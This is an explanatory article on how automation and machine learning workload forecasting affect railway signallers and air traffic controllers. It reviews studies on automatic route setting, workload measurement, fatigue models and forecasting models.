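# How machine learning decision support changes the work of transport operators

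## What transport operators do and which tasks software takes over

Transport operators control or supervise traffic in real time. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, railway signallers direct trains through a network, and remote assistants help driverless vehicles in situations that the vehicles' software cannot resolve. Most operators work at screens, often far from the traffic. On the railways, software has done part of the work for decades. Newer tools use machine learning, in which a program bases its calculations on past records instead of rules that engineers write. Some forecast how busy an operator will be, while others recommend actions or carry them out.

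### Signallers and controllers at work

Railway engineers divide track into block sections, and under normal rules only one train may occupy a section at a time. A signaller lets a train proceed by setting a route: choosing its path, moving the points (the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another) and clearing the signals along the way. The interlocking, a mechanism that blocks any route that conflicts with an existing one, provides much of the protection against collision. Mechanical interlockings date from the 1800s, as Balfe, Sharples and Wilson recount in *Impact of Automation*, and computers now do the same job. The signaller still decides mainly the order and timing of trains. If a late express and a stopping train approach the same junction, the signaller has to choose which goes first, and the choice may delay other trains further down the line.

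Besides setting routes, operators at Infrabel, which runs Belgium's rail infrastructure, move trains to other platforms to reduce delays, change the automation's settings, intervene for safety, telephone drivers and record the reasons for delays (Sobrie, Verschelde and Roets, 2023, *Explainable predictions for real-time employee workload management in railway control rooms*). Some British signallers also operate level crossings, lowering the barriers for each train and checking on camera that the road is clear.

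An en route controller looks after aircraft between airports in a sector, which is a block of airspace under one controller or a small team. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, lists the duties in *Team Position Responsibilities*. The radar controller talks to the pilots, keeps the aircraft separated, accepts aircraft from neighbouring sectors and hands them on, compares the radar display with the flight data, and makes sure every instruction goes into the computer. A second person, the radar associate, coordinates with other sectors by interphone and plans ahead. The FAA does not divide their responsibilities absolutely, and the tasks stay the same whether one, two or three people work the sector. Many other control rooms have a similar pair, called the executive and the planner. According to *Executive and Planner Controller*,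 on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, their main tools are the microphone and the telephone.

When two aircraft at the same altitude are on crossing tracks, the controller has to notice, work out how close they will come, choose which one to move, tell its pilot to climb or turn, check that the pilot reads the instruction back correctly, and record it. Air traffic control has no equivalent of the interlocking, and an aircraft cannot stop while the controller decides. An emergency adds to this work. If a crew decides to divert, the controller finds out what the crew intends and needs, works out which flights and sectors the diversion will affect, makes a plan and informs everyone concerned, in the sequence that SKYbrary's *The Area Controller* sets out. Staff at the new destination airport may not yet know that the aircraft is coming.

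Supervisors run the control room. *The ATC Shift Supervisor*, a reference article on the role, describes them as usually making the final decision on splitting a busy sector or merging quiet ones. Under the FAA's *Watch Supervision*, they also monitor traffic volume, combine positions when activity allows, assign people to positions and arrange breaks. US controllers spend on average no more than five hours of an eight-hour shift controlling traffic, and usually no more than two hours at a stretch, according to the National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025).

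A flow manager works further ahead, adjusting departure times and routes so that no sector or airport receives more traffic than it can handle. Traffic restrictions usually cause delays, so the reference article *ATM Sector Management* ranks them as a last resort. Opening more sectors is less disruptive, but each new sector needs someone to work it. According to the National Academies, the FAA delays flights when a facility has too few qualified controllers for its peak demand. Local and national flow management have so far been in separate branches of the FAA. The FAA's *System Operations Services (AJR) Realignment Overview* (2026) places the local units in the national branch so that the two work together more closely.

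### Task load and workload

An observer can measure an operator's task load by counting the trains handled, the calls answered and the seconds spent acting. Workload is the effort those demands require from a particular operator, and it depends on skill, fatigue and tools.

Brandenburger, Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues, in *Automation in Railway Operations*, had thirteen German signallers run the same timetable twice in a simulator, once setting routes by hand and once with software setting them. The signallers then rated their workload on a scale from 0 to 200, where 100 was the optimal level. The average rating was 103 with manual route setting and 82 with automation, so the signallers went from about the right amount of work to somewhat too little, a condition known as underload. Each run lasted only about fifteen minutes and the layout was new to everyone, so the experiment is poor evidence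 about workload late in a long, quiet shift.

Task load can also fall without reducing workload. Balfe and colleagues cite their own earlier qualitative research, which found that automation had reduced signallers' physical work but may have increased their mental work. To keep control of the software, the signallers had to anticipate what it would do next.

### How automatic route setting works

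The software in these studies, automatic route setting, is based on decades-old technology. In 1958 London Underground installed a machine at Kennington that read the timetable from holes in a roll of plastic, and from 1989 British Rail added a computer-controlled version to its new control centres, as Bickell describes in *Automation in railway control*.

The route-setting software holds the timetable for every train in its area. When a train approaches, it identifies the train, looks up the planned route, compares the train's timing and position with those of other trains, and sets the route. If late trains compete for the same track, an algorithm ranks them. The interlocking still checks every route, so a poor choice by the algorithm normally delays trains by minutes and does not put two trains in one section. In normal running, the software can set routes for every timetabled train.

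The route-setting software does not display the route it is about to set. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) describes how signallers rely on experience to predict it. A signaller who expects a bad choice can set a different route first, or disable the automation over one stretch of track. These small interventions are common, but signallers rarely switch the software off altogether, and they do so mostly in extreme disruption. This is one reason to be careful with laboratory research on automation, where participants are often novices and can typically only turn the machine on or off.

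### Stages, levels and grades of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four stages of a task at which a machine can help: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. The scheme is useful because a system can be highly automated at one stage and hardly at all at another. Balfe and colleagues applied it to three ways of signalling. In manual operation, the signaller sets each route. With auto-routes, the signaller sets a path once, and every train that reaches the start of that path follows it until the signaller cancels it. Automatic route setting is the most automated of the three.

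| Stage | Task | Manual | Auto-routes | Automatic route setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Locate and identify the train | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Analysing | Recognise that a train needs a route | Signaller | Machine | Machine |
| Analysing | Check route, timing and conflicts | Signaller | Signaller | Machine |
| Choosing | Decide the route | Signaller | Signaller | Machine |
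| Choosing | Check that the route is safe | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Choosing | Decide when to set it | Signaller | Machine | Machine |
| Acting | Set the route | Signaller | Machine | Machine |

The table covers only the routing of trains. It leaves out telephone calls, failures and monitoring, so the last column does not mean that nobody is needed.

Within a stage, automation also varies by level. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) sets out a ten-level scale for choosing and acting. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person. Software up to level 5 is decision support, because nothing happens until a person agrees.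 From level 6 upwards the software can act without that agreement, as automatic route setting does when it sets a route unless the signaller intervenes first.

The National Research Council proposed setting the level of automation according to what can go wrong. Handing an aircraft over to the next controller has predictable consequences and carries little risk, so a machine may do it. The council wanted lower levels of automation for instructions to pilots, because a pilot may be unable to comply or may follow an instruction incorrectly.

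Railways have their own scale for automation in running trains, summarised in the European Union Agency for Railways' *The Changing Role of Staff in Automated Railway Operation*. At grade 1, a driver controls the train while a protection system monitors the speed limits. At grade 2, software adjusts the speed, and the driver stays in the cab to watch the instruments and the track. A grade 3 train has no driver in the cab, only an attendant on board who checks the doors, and a grade 4 train has no staff on board. The grades don't cover signalling, so a grade 1 train can run under automatic route setting.

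Niels Brandenburger, who wrote the agency's paper and led the simulator study of signallers, disputes the idea that people drop out one grade at a time. Brandenburger expects engineers to automate routine driving, which is perhaps 70 to 80 per cent of the problem. The rest is missing train protection, faults that are hard to diagnose, bad weather and sports fans who force the doors open. Brandenburger would have the train call a remote operator when it reaches the limits of its automation, much as a driverless car calls its remote assistant. At grade 4, a person would then work in a control room instead of the cab.

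### Rules and machine learning

Engineers wrote the rules of automatic route setting, so when something goes wrong they can look for the rule responsible. Bickell describes an accident near Witham in Essex in 2013, when a train killed a cyclist at a level crossing. The red lights were working, but some users had lost patience with the long closures. Investigators found, among other things, that a designer had added a rule to the automatic route setting to delay the crossing's operation, without realising that the interlocking already provided for such a delay.

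A trained model has no written rule that a signaller can look up to explain a decision. *Explaining decision making in railway route decision using SHAP* presents a machine learning counterpart to rule-based route setting, trained on historical railway data, with preliminary tests in the Derby area. Its developers attach SHAP values to each decision, which show how far each input, such as a track change, moved the model's prediction up or down. These values help a signaller see which inputs influenced a particular decision, but they don't provide a rule that the signaller could apply to the next one.

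A system that uses machine learning can be less automated than one that doesn't. The Belgian system of Sobrie and colleagues forecasts each operator's workload for the next 15 minutes and shows the result to a supervisor, who decides what to do about it. In the four-stage scheme, its automation goes no further than analysis, whereas automatic route setting, which is decades older and uses no machine learning, also automates decisions and actions. European railways are pursuing both decision support and automated decisions for traffic management. FP1 MOTIONAL's *Real Time Intelligence* (2026), a set of posters from a May 2026 event, groups demonstrations of both under one heading.

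Research on automatic route setting applies only partly to tools that learn. Its findings about the work left to the operator should carry over well. When software sets the routes, the signaller watches and occasionally steps in, and this is probably just as dull when the software is a trained model. Findings about how signallers trust and predict the system are a weaker guide. Every signaller whom Balfe and colleagues observed had worked with the system for at least five years, long enough to learn how it behaved, whereas a model's behaviour can change whenever its developers retrain it. However, earlier research by the same group suggested that even automatic route setting was complex enough to limit how well signallers understood it and worked with it. Findings about reliability do not carry over at all, and developers have to measure it afresh for each model and each line.

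### Where the saved time goes

Balfe and colleagues recorded every five seconds what 21 British signallers were doing, over 24 sessions of 90 minutes. Automatic route setting was running in all but one session. On average, the signallers spent 48 per cent of the time only monitoring, 11 per cent planning, 9 per cent intervening and 8 per cent communicating. Another 22 per cent was "quiet time", such as conversation, reading newspapers or making tea, and this share ranged from 4 to 66 per cent between sessions. The researchers did not observe the same desks under manual operation, so it is unclear how much of this time the software had freed.

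The evidence on safety is mixed. In a simulator experiment, Balfe and colleagues found that workload fell as automation increased, in both normal running and disruption, and that performance varied least between signallers under automatic route setting. However, their earlier qualitative research found that automation did not reduce workload during disruption, when signallers most need relief. Too little work is also a hazard. *Workload Dynamics in Safety-Critical Monitoring Roles* (2025), a modelling study with Belgian railway data, links both stress and boredom to a higher risk of error. The evidence is also limited. *Charting the landscape of rail human factors and automation* (2025) reviewed 65 studies and found that they dealt mainly with drivers, used small samples and paid little attention to operators' communications.

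Operators can keep the time that software saves in reserve for the next failure. They can also spend it on more monitoring, but the National Research Council lists detecting rare, unexpected events among controllers' vulnerabilities, and long spells of watching may also erode skill and awareness. Alternatively, managers can use the time to give each operator more trains or a larger sector. This may be tempting in the United States, where the controller workforce shrank from 15,211 at the start of the 2013 fiscal year to 13,448 at the end of 2023, according to the National Academies.

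## Measuring workload and its upper and lower limits

Most of an operator's effort is mental, so researchers can't measure it directly. They infer it by timing how long the operator spends acting, asking the operator for a rating, or recording bodily signals such as eye movements. The choice of measure matters because a control room can set a workload limit only on the measure it collects.

### Seconds of logged action

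The Belgian control rooms log every action their operators take, more than five million tasks a month. Sobrie and colleagues sorted traffic controllers' actions from February 2022 into six categories and totalled each category for every workstation and 15-minute interval.

| Category | What the log counts | Intervals with none |
|---|---|---|
| Moving trains | Opening signals | 0.7% |
| Adapting routes | Changing tracks and platforms to reduce delays | 40.7% |
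| Changing the automation | Adjusting automatic route setting | 16.3% |
| Safety actions | Safety interventions | 78.2% |
| Telephone calls | Calls with train drivers | 60.6% |
| Justifying delays | Recording the reasons for delays | 48.7% |

Only the first category is present in almost every interval. Controllers take no safety action in nearly four out of five intervals, and they don't speak to a driver by telephone in three out of five. An average over a whole shift would hide how unevenly this work arrives, which is one reason the machine learning forecast built on these categories uses 15-minute steps.

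A log takes no effort from the operator and covers every shift, and operators cannot adjust the figures to look more capable. But it does not record watching or thinking. The Belgian scheme describes its first category as monitoring, yet the only monitoring it counts is the opening of signals. If a controller follows a late freight train for ten minutes, considers holding it and rightly decides not to, the log records none of that work.

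The gap between logged and actual work is probably large. The British signallers whom Balfe and colleagues observed spent well over half their time monitoring or planning, and a log of the Belgian kind would record almost none of that. It would not record quiet time either, so the hardest thinking of a shift could be indistinguishable from rest in the data.

The log misses other work too. The telephone category covers calls with drivers but not conversations with the colleague at the next desk. The log includes the few seconds it takes to change the automation, but not the time spent beforehand working out what the automation is about to do. Adding up the seconds also weights them equally, although a minute on a safety intervention is presumably harder than a minute typing in the reason for a delay.

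In *Comparison of real-time relative workload measurements in rail signallers*, van Broekhoven (2016) compared data from the systems at a Dutch rail control post with signallers' ratings, their skin conductance and an observer's record of their behaviour. The system data on communication, manual actions and task switching distinguished higher workload from lower, but the data on monitoring and planning did not. The comparison covered only three cases, but the results fit the suspicion that computer records capture actions well but attention poorly.

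A supervisor who relies on logged actions can misjudge how busy signallers are, as an example with invented figures shows. Two signallers each log 300 seconds of action in the same 15-minute interval: 120 seconds opening signals, 60 adapting routes, 80 on the telephone and 40 justifying delays. The first has worked at their desk for ten years, and the trains are on time. Watching and planning take another 120 seconds of full attention, and the rest of the interval is slack. The second learned their desk last month, and two late trains are heading for the same junction. Deciding which should go first and checking which route the software will set takes another 480 seconds.

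The two signallers' logs were identical, but the first had used 420 of the 900 seconds, or 47 per cent, and the second had used 780, or 87 per cent. If a driver had also rung about a fault, in a call lasting 150 seconds, the first signaller would have had plenty of time for it. The second would have needed 930 seconds, 30 more than were available, so something would have had to wait or go unchecked.

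*Competent, Not Necessarily Confident*, a simulator study of air traffic controllers, uses a common definition of mental workload, broadly the ratio between the resources a person has available and the demands of the task. The controllers worked sectors for which they held no formal endorsement. The researchers expected slightly higher workload and stress, and some loss of situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next. They did not necessarily expect worse performance, provided that these changes stayed within acceptable limits.

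### Operators' own ratings

Researchers can ask operators about what the log leaves out. The quickest method is to have them rate their workload with a single number as they work, as on the five-point Instantaneous Self Assessment scale. For *The relationship between workload and performance in air traffic control*, Edwards, Martin and colleagues (2017) used a similar scale in a simulation at NASA. It ran from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high) and lit up on the controller's workstation every three minutes. The NASA Task Load Index takes longer because operators give six ratings, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

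A Swedish study by Lemetti, Meyer and colleagues, *Predicting Air Traffic Controller Workload from Eye-Tracking Data with Machine Learning*, used an adapted Cooper-Harper scale, whose ten points are tied to questions about the situation. A score of 1 to 3 means that the controller can solve the situation without major disturbances. A score of 4 to 6 means that solving it requires measures that reduce capacity, such as keeping some aircraft out of the sector. At 7 to 9, the controller can manage only with reduced situation awareness, and at 10, the controller cannot manage even with reduced awareness.

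The researchers chose this scale because earlier work by some of them had found problems with simpler numerical scales. Those were too coarse to follow small changes, and controllers could give a quick, plausible answer without recalling what each number meant. Controllers could also report less workload than they felt because they wanted to look capable. The longer scale did not solve this, as very few of the Swedish controllers' scores went above 4 even though one scenario was meant to impose a heavy workload.

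Lemetti and colleagues therefore redrew the categories, counting a score of 1 as low workload, 2 and 3 as medium, and 4 or more as high. This was a reasonable response to the data, but "high" now begins at the first score that, on the original scale, means traffic should be limited, well before a controller is unable to cope. The scale also doesn't measure boredom. A controller with one aircraft and a controller with a few more that are easy to manage can both answer 1, although the first may be close to falling asleep.

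Asking operators about their workload can also add to it. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), a study of people supervising drones, estimated workload from bodily signals and divided it into components such as visual, speech and auditory. The speech and auditory components came from participants answering the researchers' questions about workload and situation awareness.

### Eye movements and other bodily signals

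Bodily signals could in principle show effort during periods when a log records nothing, without interrupting anyone. Lemetti and colleagues tested this idea on 18 licensed air traffic controllers, nine women and nine men, who had almost twenty years' experience on average. Each worked a light, a moderate and a heavy scenario of 35 to 45 minutes in a simulator of Swedish en route airspace. To check that the scenarios differed, the researchers and an operational expert assigned points to each event, such as two for an aircraft entering the sector and seven for a conflict between a climbing and a cruising aircraft. One controller's three runs totalled 142, 221 and 538 points.

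Two infrared cameras below the main screen recorded the controller's eyes and head 250 times a second. Every three minutes, a sound prompted the controller to say a Cooper-Harper score aloud. The recording worked in 53 of the 54 runs and gave 667 three-minute slots. For each slot, the researchers calculated 42 features, such as the average length of a blink, the variation in pupil diameter and how much the head turned from side to side.

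They then trained eight types of model to predict the controller's rating from these features. The most successful was k-nearest neighbours, which finds the most similar slots in the training data and takes a vote among their ratings.

The researchers judged the models by F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that combines two measures. For the high workload level, these are the share of slots a model labels high that really are high, and the share of all high slots that it correctly labels. They calculated F1 for each workload level and averaged the results, so that a rare level counted as much as a common one.

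| Task | All 42 features | Best selection of features |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels (high or not) | 0.849 | 0.870, with 28 features |
| Three levels (low, medium, high) | 0.778 | 0.788, with 36 features |

For the simpler task, seven features gave 0.864, nearly as good as a much larger set. Variation in a signal was often more useful to the model than its average, perhaps because attention or stress fluctuates more when the work is hard.

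These scores would probably be lower for a controller whose data was not used in training. The researchers shuffled the slots from all 18 people, trained on nine tenths and tested on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every slot had been tested. The training data therefore usually included other slots from the same person as the test slot, often from the same run. This particularly helps a nearest-neighbour method, because the slots with the most similar eye data are likely to come from the same controller. Lemetti and colleagues propose, as future work, keeping each person's data entirely in training or entirely in testing.

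A smaller reason for caution is that the high class contains only around fifty examples, because about a fifth of the slots in the heavy scenario had a high rating and almost none in the other two did. Another is that the researchers selected features using the same slots on which they reported the final scores, which tends to inflate them. More fundamentally, the model learns to reproduce ratings, so if controllers understate their workload, a model that matches their ratings perfectly will understate it too.

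Other signals are also promising but have similar problems. Lemetti and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment with 35 controllers, in which Sciaraffa and colleagues used scalp electrodes to distinguish three levels of workload with 84 per cent accuracy. However, Charles and Nixon reviewed 58 articles and concluded that no single bodily measure reliably separates levels of workload. Different measures may also track different things. *fNIRS, EEG, ECG, and GSR reveal an effect of complex, dynamically changing environments*, a 2025 study that recorded brain, heart and skin signals, found an effect on cognitive load and performance but none on physiological stress.

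### From a workload boundary to a comfort zone

None of these measures has a built-in threshold for excessive workload. The usual starting point is an inverted U, in which performance is poor when workload is very low, improves as it rises, and falls again when it becomes excessive. People under heavy load fix on one part of the problem and adapt badly to changes elsewhere, while those under light load get bored or drowsy and their attention lapses. The National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997) therefore treated air traffic controllers' workload as a continuum and argued for understanding both ends. It also warned that controllers have no typical workload profile, because patterns differ between en route centres, approach control and towers.

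The six Belgian categories come from a 2019 paper in which Topcu, Triantis and Roets estimated an upper workload boundary for Belgian railway control. The idea of such a boundary goes back to the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who argued in the 1990s that pressure to save money pushes an organisation towards the most work its staff will bear, while the staff's own wish to save effort can push it towards accidents. Estimating this metaphorical boundary from operational data lets a control room compare it with its own figures. But a boundary measured in logged seconds leaves out silent monitoring, which the log doesn't record, and an upper boundary doesn't help when operators have too little to do.

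In *Workload Dynamics in Safety-Critical Monitoring Roles*, Liu, Triantis and Roets model both the upper and lower limits of workload using system dynamics, which simulates quantities that build up and drain away over time. They calibrated the model with operational data from Infrabel's traffic controllers. They call the range between the underload and overload thresholds the "comfort zone". Outside it, boredom or stress makes fatigue accumulate, and errors become more likely.

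The thresholds also move. As *Fatigue dynamics in safety-critical monitoring roles*, an earlier version of the model, describes it, fatigue narrows the comfort zone, and a narrower zone makes fatigue accumulate faster. This is a reinforcing loop. A simple set of equations, which illustrates the mechanism and is not the published model, would be:

Change in fatigue per hour = a × max(0, W − U) + b × max(0, L − W) − r

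U = U₀ − c × F

L = L₀ + d × F

Here W is workload, F is fatigue, and U and L are the overload and underload thresholds. U₀ and L₀ are the thresholds for a rested operator, r is recovery, and a, b, c and d are positive numbers that determine how sensitive a person is. The first term adds fatigue when workload is above U, and the second when it is below L. In the comfort zone between the thresholds, both terms are zero and the operator recovers.

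Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rested signaller is comfortable with 3 to 10 minutes of work in every 15. Several hours at 2 minutes count as underload, and the resulting fatigue narrows the comfortable range to between 4 and 8 minutes. Now 3.5 minutes of work is too little and 9 is too much, although both were comfortable at the start of the shift. A dull night can therefore leave an operator less able to deal with a busy early morning.

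The calibrated Belgian model gives numerical values for both thresholds, but these change with fatigue, so no single pair of values applies to a whole shift. Its developers also report that the operational data support a feedback between workload and error. One plausible explanation is that correcting a mistake adds to the operator's work, though a mistake could also change how the operator works afterwards.

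The lower threshold matters most on the night shift. In *Modelling the dynamics of mental workload and fatigue in safety-critical monitoring roles*, another early version, 85 to 86 per cent of simulated work-hours in the morning and afternoon shifts fell inside the comfort range, but only 59 per cent did at night, mainly because of underload. A rule that only capped workload would have missed most of this problem. Still, if the operational data record only what controllers did, controllers may have done more watching and planning in some of those underloaded hours than the figures reflect.

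Records of actual errors partly support the model's components. Roets and Folkard analysed nearly 8 million hours of traffic control work between 2013 and 2018 and found that safety-critical errors were associated with higher values of their Hourly Risk Index, a measure for assessing staff rosters. This links errors to how shifts are arranged but doesn't test the two workload thresholds. Liu's dissertation, *Enhancing Safety in Critical Monitoring Systems* (2024), contains a more direct test, in which Belgian controllers' performance improved as workload rose, up to a threshold.

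The same research is less clear about automation. According to the dissertation, performance may decline when controllers rely on automation too heavily. But according to Liu's summary of the related journal article, *The Relationships among Workload, Automation Reliance, and Human Errors* (Liu, Triantis and Roets, 2024), errors are fewest when work is either mostly manual or mostly automated. The two accounts conflict on heavily automated work, so neither is a safe basis for deciding how much automation a controller should use.

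Automation can also push some staff towards underload and others towards overload at the same time. Europe's Rail's *D32.4* (2026) examined the move from grade 1 train automation to grade 2, where software adjusts the speed. A desk study of Swedish railways found that drivers became more exposed to underload, boredom and fatigue. In a Dutch simulation with several kinds of staff, workload rose for the traffic and network controllers. Measuring only the drivers would have made the change look like a reduction in work.

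Some studies use fixed limits instead of moving ones. The drone study treated a workload estimate below 20 as underload and one above 60 as overload. Participants' estimates never came close to 60, but they fell below 20 while the first task was building up and briefly at other times. Fixed limits are easier to apply, but they don't account for how a person may change between the first minute and the last hour of a shift.

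### How earlier demand affects present workload

Edwards and colleagues tested whether the same level of traffic feels different to controllers depending on the level before it. Eight retired en route controllers worked 90-minute simulations in which traffic went from low to high and back to low, or from high to low and back to high. Each level lasted 20 minutes, with ten-minute transitions in between. In one condition, the controllers found and resolved conflicts themselves and timed the arrivals. In another, software dealt with the conflicts while the controllers timed the arrivals and monitored the software. Some routine tasks, such as handing aircraft to the next sector, were automated throughout.

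Under mostly manual control, the controllers gave the first quiet period an average rating of 2.78 out of 6. After a busy period, they rated equally light traffic at 3.33, a statistically significant increase. With software handling conflicts, the rating rose from 2.59 to 3.01, but this increase was not quite significant. The researchers doubt that leftover work explains the rise, because the controllers had absorbed any remaining delays during the transition.

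However, tiredness may have contributed as much as the preceding traffic to the 3.33 rating, which came after an hour of work. In the runs that started with high traffic, the quiet period in the middle also followed a busy one, but under manual control the controllers rated it at only 2.87. The effects of tiredness and traffic are hard to separate in an experiment with eight people.

Busy traffic also seemed to feel harder after a quiet start. Controllers working manually rated it 4.06 in that case, against 3.67 when it opened a session and 3.85 when it closed one. Edwards and colleagues suggest that a quiet start may lower alertness, whereas a lull between two busy periods lets controllers recover and prepare. Earlier research on changing demand has produced conflicting results, so this is best treated as a hypothesis.

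The ratings followed the number of aircraft closely, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.85, but they began to rise slightly before traffic built up and to fall slightly after it eased. Controllers may have been planning for aircraft that had not yet arrived, and then taking time to wind down.

Workload was less consistently related to performance. Controllers had to get each arriving aircraft to a set point within 30 seconds of its scheduled time, and they did so for about 90 per cent of flights. Delays tended to rise and fall with workload ratings in the high-low-high runs, but the two were almost unrelated in the low-high-low runs. In those runs, the largest average delays came in the last half hour, when traffic was light again.

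## Forecasting workload with machine learning

Logs and ratings measure an operator's current workload, but a supervisor who wants to relieve someone before a busy spell needs a workload forecast for the next 15 minutes or hour. The system that Sobrie and colleagues built for Infrabel produces this forecast for every workstation, and several other groups have built models for air traffic sectors.

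### How the Belgian system works

The Belgian forecasts use the seconds of work logged in each 15-minute interval, along with other facts that might help predict upcoming workload. These include the number of trains the controller is monitoring, how late the trains are, the controller's experience and training, and how much the controller is using automation. A traffic controller and a safety controller share each zone, so the inputs also cover the partner's situation. The forecasts also use the control room and the time, because some rooms and hours are always busier than others.

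Sobrie and colleagues predict separately whether a type of work occurs in an interval and how many seconds it takes. They borrowed this approach from economists, who call the underlying difficulty a sample selection problem. Most types of work are absent from a large share of intervals, which makes the seconds hard to predict directly with one model. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 per cent of intervals contain no telephone call and the rest contain 100 seconds of calls. A model that can't tell the two apart will make the smallest squared error by predicting 40 seconds every time, an amount that never occurs. Presence and amount may also have different causes. A late train may make a call more likely, while the length of the call depends on what has gone wrong.

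The first stage predicts whether each kind of work will occur. It uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sequence in order and carries information forward from one step to the next. One half of the network, the encoder, condenses the last four intervals into a set of numbers, c. The other half, the decoder, predicts the next four intervals one at a time, and each prediction draws on the ones before it:

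ŷₘ = E(yₘ | yₘ₋₁, …, y₁, c)

Here yₘ is 1 if the work occurs in future interval m and 0 if it does not, and ŷₘ is the model's estimate, which works as a score between the two. Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to make the average squared error as small as possible over N training examples and M future intervals:

minimise over θ: (1 / MN) × Σₘ Σₙ (yₘₙ − ŷₘₙ(θ))²

A threshold then turns each score into a yes-or-no forecast. The researchers tuned it for each category, from 0.1 for safety actions to 0.9 for changes to the automation. At 0.1, even a fairly low score counts as a forecast of safety work, which suits a rare category. They skipped this stage for moving trains, because controllers do that in almost every interval.

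The second stage predicts how many seconds the work will take. It uses XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting some of the error that the previous trees left. For total workload, the best version had 100 trees, none of which asked more than three questions in a row, such as whether delays exceed a certain level. Training minimises

Σᵢ l(ŷᵢ, yᵢ) + Σⱼ Ω(fⱼ), where Ω(f) = γT + ½λ‖w‖²

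The first sum is the prediction error over all examples. The second penalizes complexity. T is the number of end points in a tree, w contains the amounts the tree assigns to them, and γ and λ set how heavily T and w count. Without the penalty, the trees could fit chance patterns in the training month that will not recur.

The forecast for a category is zero if the first stage's score is below the threshold, and the second stage's estimate otherwise. Mistakes in the first stage therefore affect the forecast. If the first stage misses a telephone call, the forecast includes no time for it, however well the second stage estimates call lengths.

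The supervisor sees the result on two screens. One shows a plan of the control room that marks overloaded and underloaded operators. The other uses SHAP values to show how much each input contributed to the forecast for a single workstation.

### How accurate the Belgian forecasts are

The researchers judged the first stage by its AUC, which is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen interval with a telephone call a higher score than one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For the second stage, they reported the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, and a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks all intervals correctly from least to most work.

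| Category | AUC, next four intervals | Error in seconds, next interval | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving trains | Not needed | 17.5 | 0.73 |
| Adapting routes | 0.73–0.74 | 43.5 | 0.42 |
| Changing the automation | 0.84–0.86 | 19.1 | 0.56 |
| Safety actions | 0.82 | 9.1 | 0.41 |
| Telephone calls | 0.77–0.78 | 66.0 | 0.42 |
| Justifying delays | 0.71–0.72 | 55.6 | 0.28 |

The AUC is almost the same for predictions of the next 15 minutes as for predictions of the last 15 minutes of the coming hour. This is useful for planning but slightly suspicious, since the near future should be easier to predict. The AUC may change so little because the first stage relies mostly on stable facts, such as the workstation and the time of day, and less on how the traffic is developing.

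Safety actions have the smallest error, at 9.1 seconds, but this doesn't make them the easiest to forecast, because they are absent from 78 per cent of intervals. If they took 20 seconds whenever they occurred (an invented figure), a model that always predicted zero would have almost the same error, √(0.218 × 20²) or about 9.3 seconds. The comparison is rough because Sobrie and colleagues don't say whether their error covers every interval or only those with some safety work. The rank correlation is a better guide to how well the model forecasts safety actions, and at 0.41 it is modest.

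The table has no figure for total workload, which is what a supervisor would probably act on. The six errors would combine to about 100 seconds, or a ninth of the interval, if they were independent. They probably aren't, because a disruption that leads to unexpected calls also leads to unexpected changes of route. The total is therefore likely to be least accurate during disruptions, when it matters most.

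The 2023 paper also does not compare its results with a simple baseline, such as a forecast that the next 15 minutes will be like the last, or describe how the researchers kept test data separate from training data. Sobrie, Verschelde and Roets (2024), in *Explainable real-time predictive analytics on employee workload in digital railway control rooms*, compared a wide range of machine learning and deep learning models. They still predicted whether there would be work separately from how much there would be. LightGBM, which builds decision trees in succession as XGBoost does, performed best. Deep learning is not necessarily better on data of this kind, with a few dozen meaningful columns, and tree models are quicker to train and explain.

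The 2024 article calls the supervisor's tool a proof of concept. *Explainable predictive analytics and decision support for real-time control room management*, a dissertation from the same year on the Infrabel tools, reported that users mostly liked the tool but concluded that it needed further validation and refinement.

### Air traffic forecasts

Air traffic researchers have often had no equivalent of the Belgian log, so their models have had to predict something else. In *Learning Air Traffic Controller Workload from Past Sector Operations*, Gianazza labelled the workload in a sector at a given moment using the decisions of French control rooms. The label was low if the control room had merged the sector with its neighbours, normal if it was operating the sector as it was, and high if it had split the sector into smaller ones.

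This gave Gianazza about 140,000 training examples from one week of data on 511 sectors, far more than any experiment with ratings could produce. The models had six inputs: the sector's volume, the number of aircraft in it, the traffic due within 15 minutes and within an hour, the average rate of climb or descent, and the number of crossing tracks. On a second week of data, gradient-boosted trees predicted the right label 82.5 per cent of the time, a neural network 81.9 per cent, and a simpler linear method 71.4 per cent. The trees correctly labelled 92 per cent of the high cases but only 77 per cent of the low ones.

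Those percentages come from data in which Gianazza had made the three labels equally common. High workload may be much rarer in a real control room, and a larger share of the model's warnings would then be false. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 cases are high workload and the model identifies 46 of them. If it also mislabels a tenth of the other 950 as high, it produces 95 false alarms, and only about a third of its warnings are correct.

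A more direct target is the number of instructions a controller is about to give. In *Air Traffic Controller Task Demand via Graph Neural Networks*, Henderson, Gould and colleagues (2025) predicted how many heading, level and speed instructions controllers would give in the next ten minutes to aircraft already in a busy sector above London. They represented the traffic as a graph in which each point was an aircraft, and a link joined two aircraft if the ranges of altitude they might occupy overlapped. A graph neural network passes information along the links, so its estimate for one aircraft takes account of others that might get in its way.

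The network's predictions were off by 1.83 instructions on average. A simple rule that counted one instruction for each aircraft still needing clearance to its sector exit altitude was off by 3.44. XGBoost, which had no information about links between aircraft, was off by 1.86, so most of the network's gain over the simple rule did not depend on those links.

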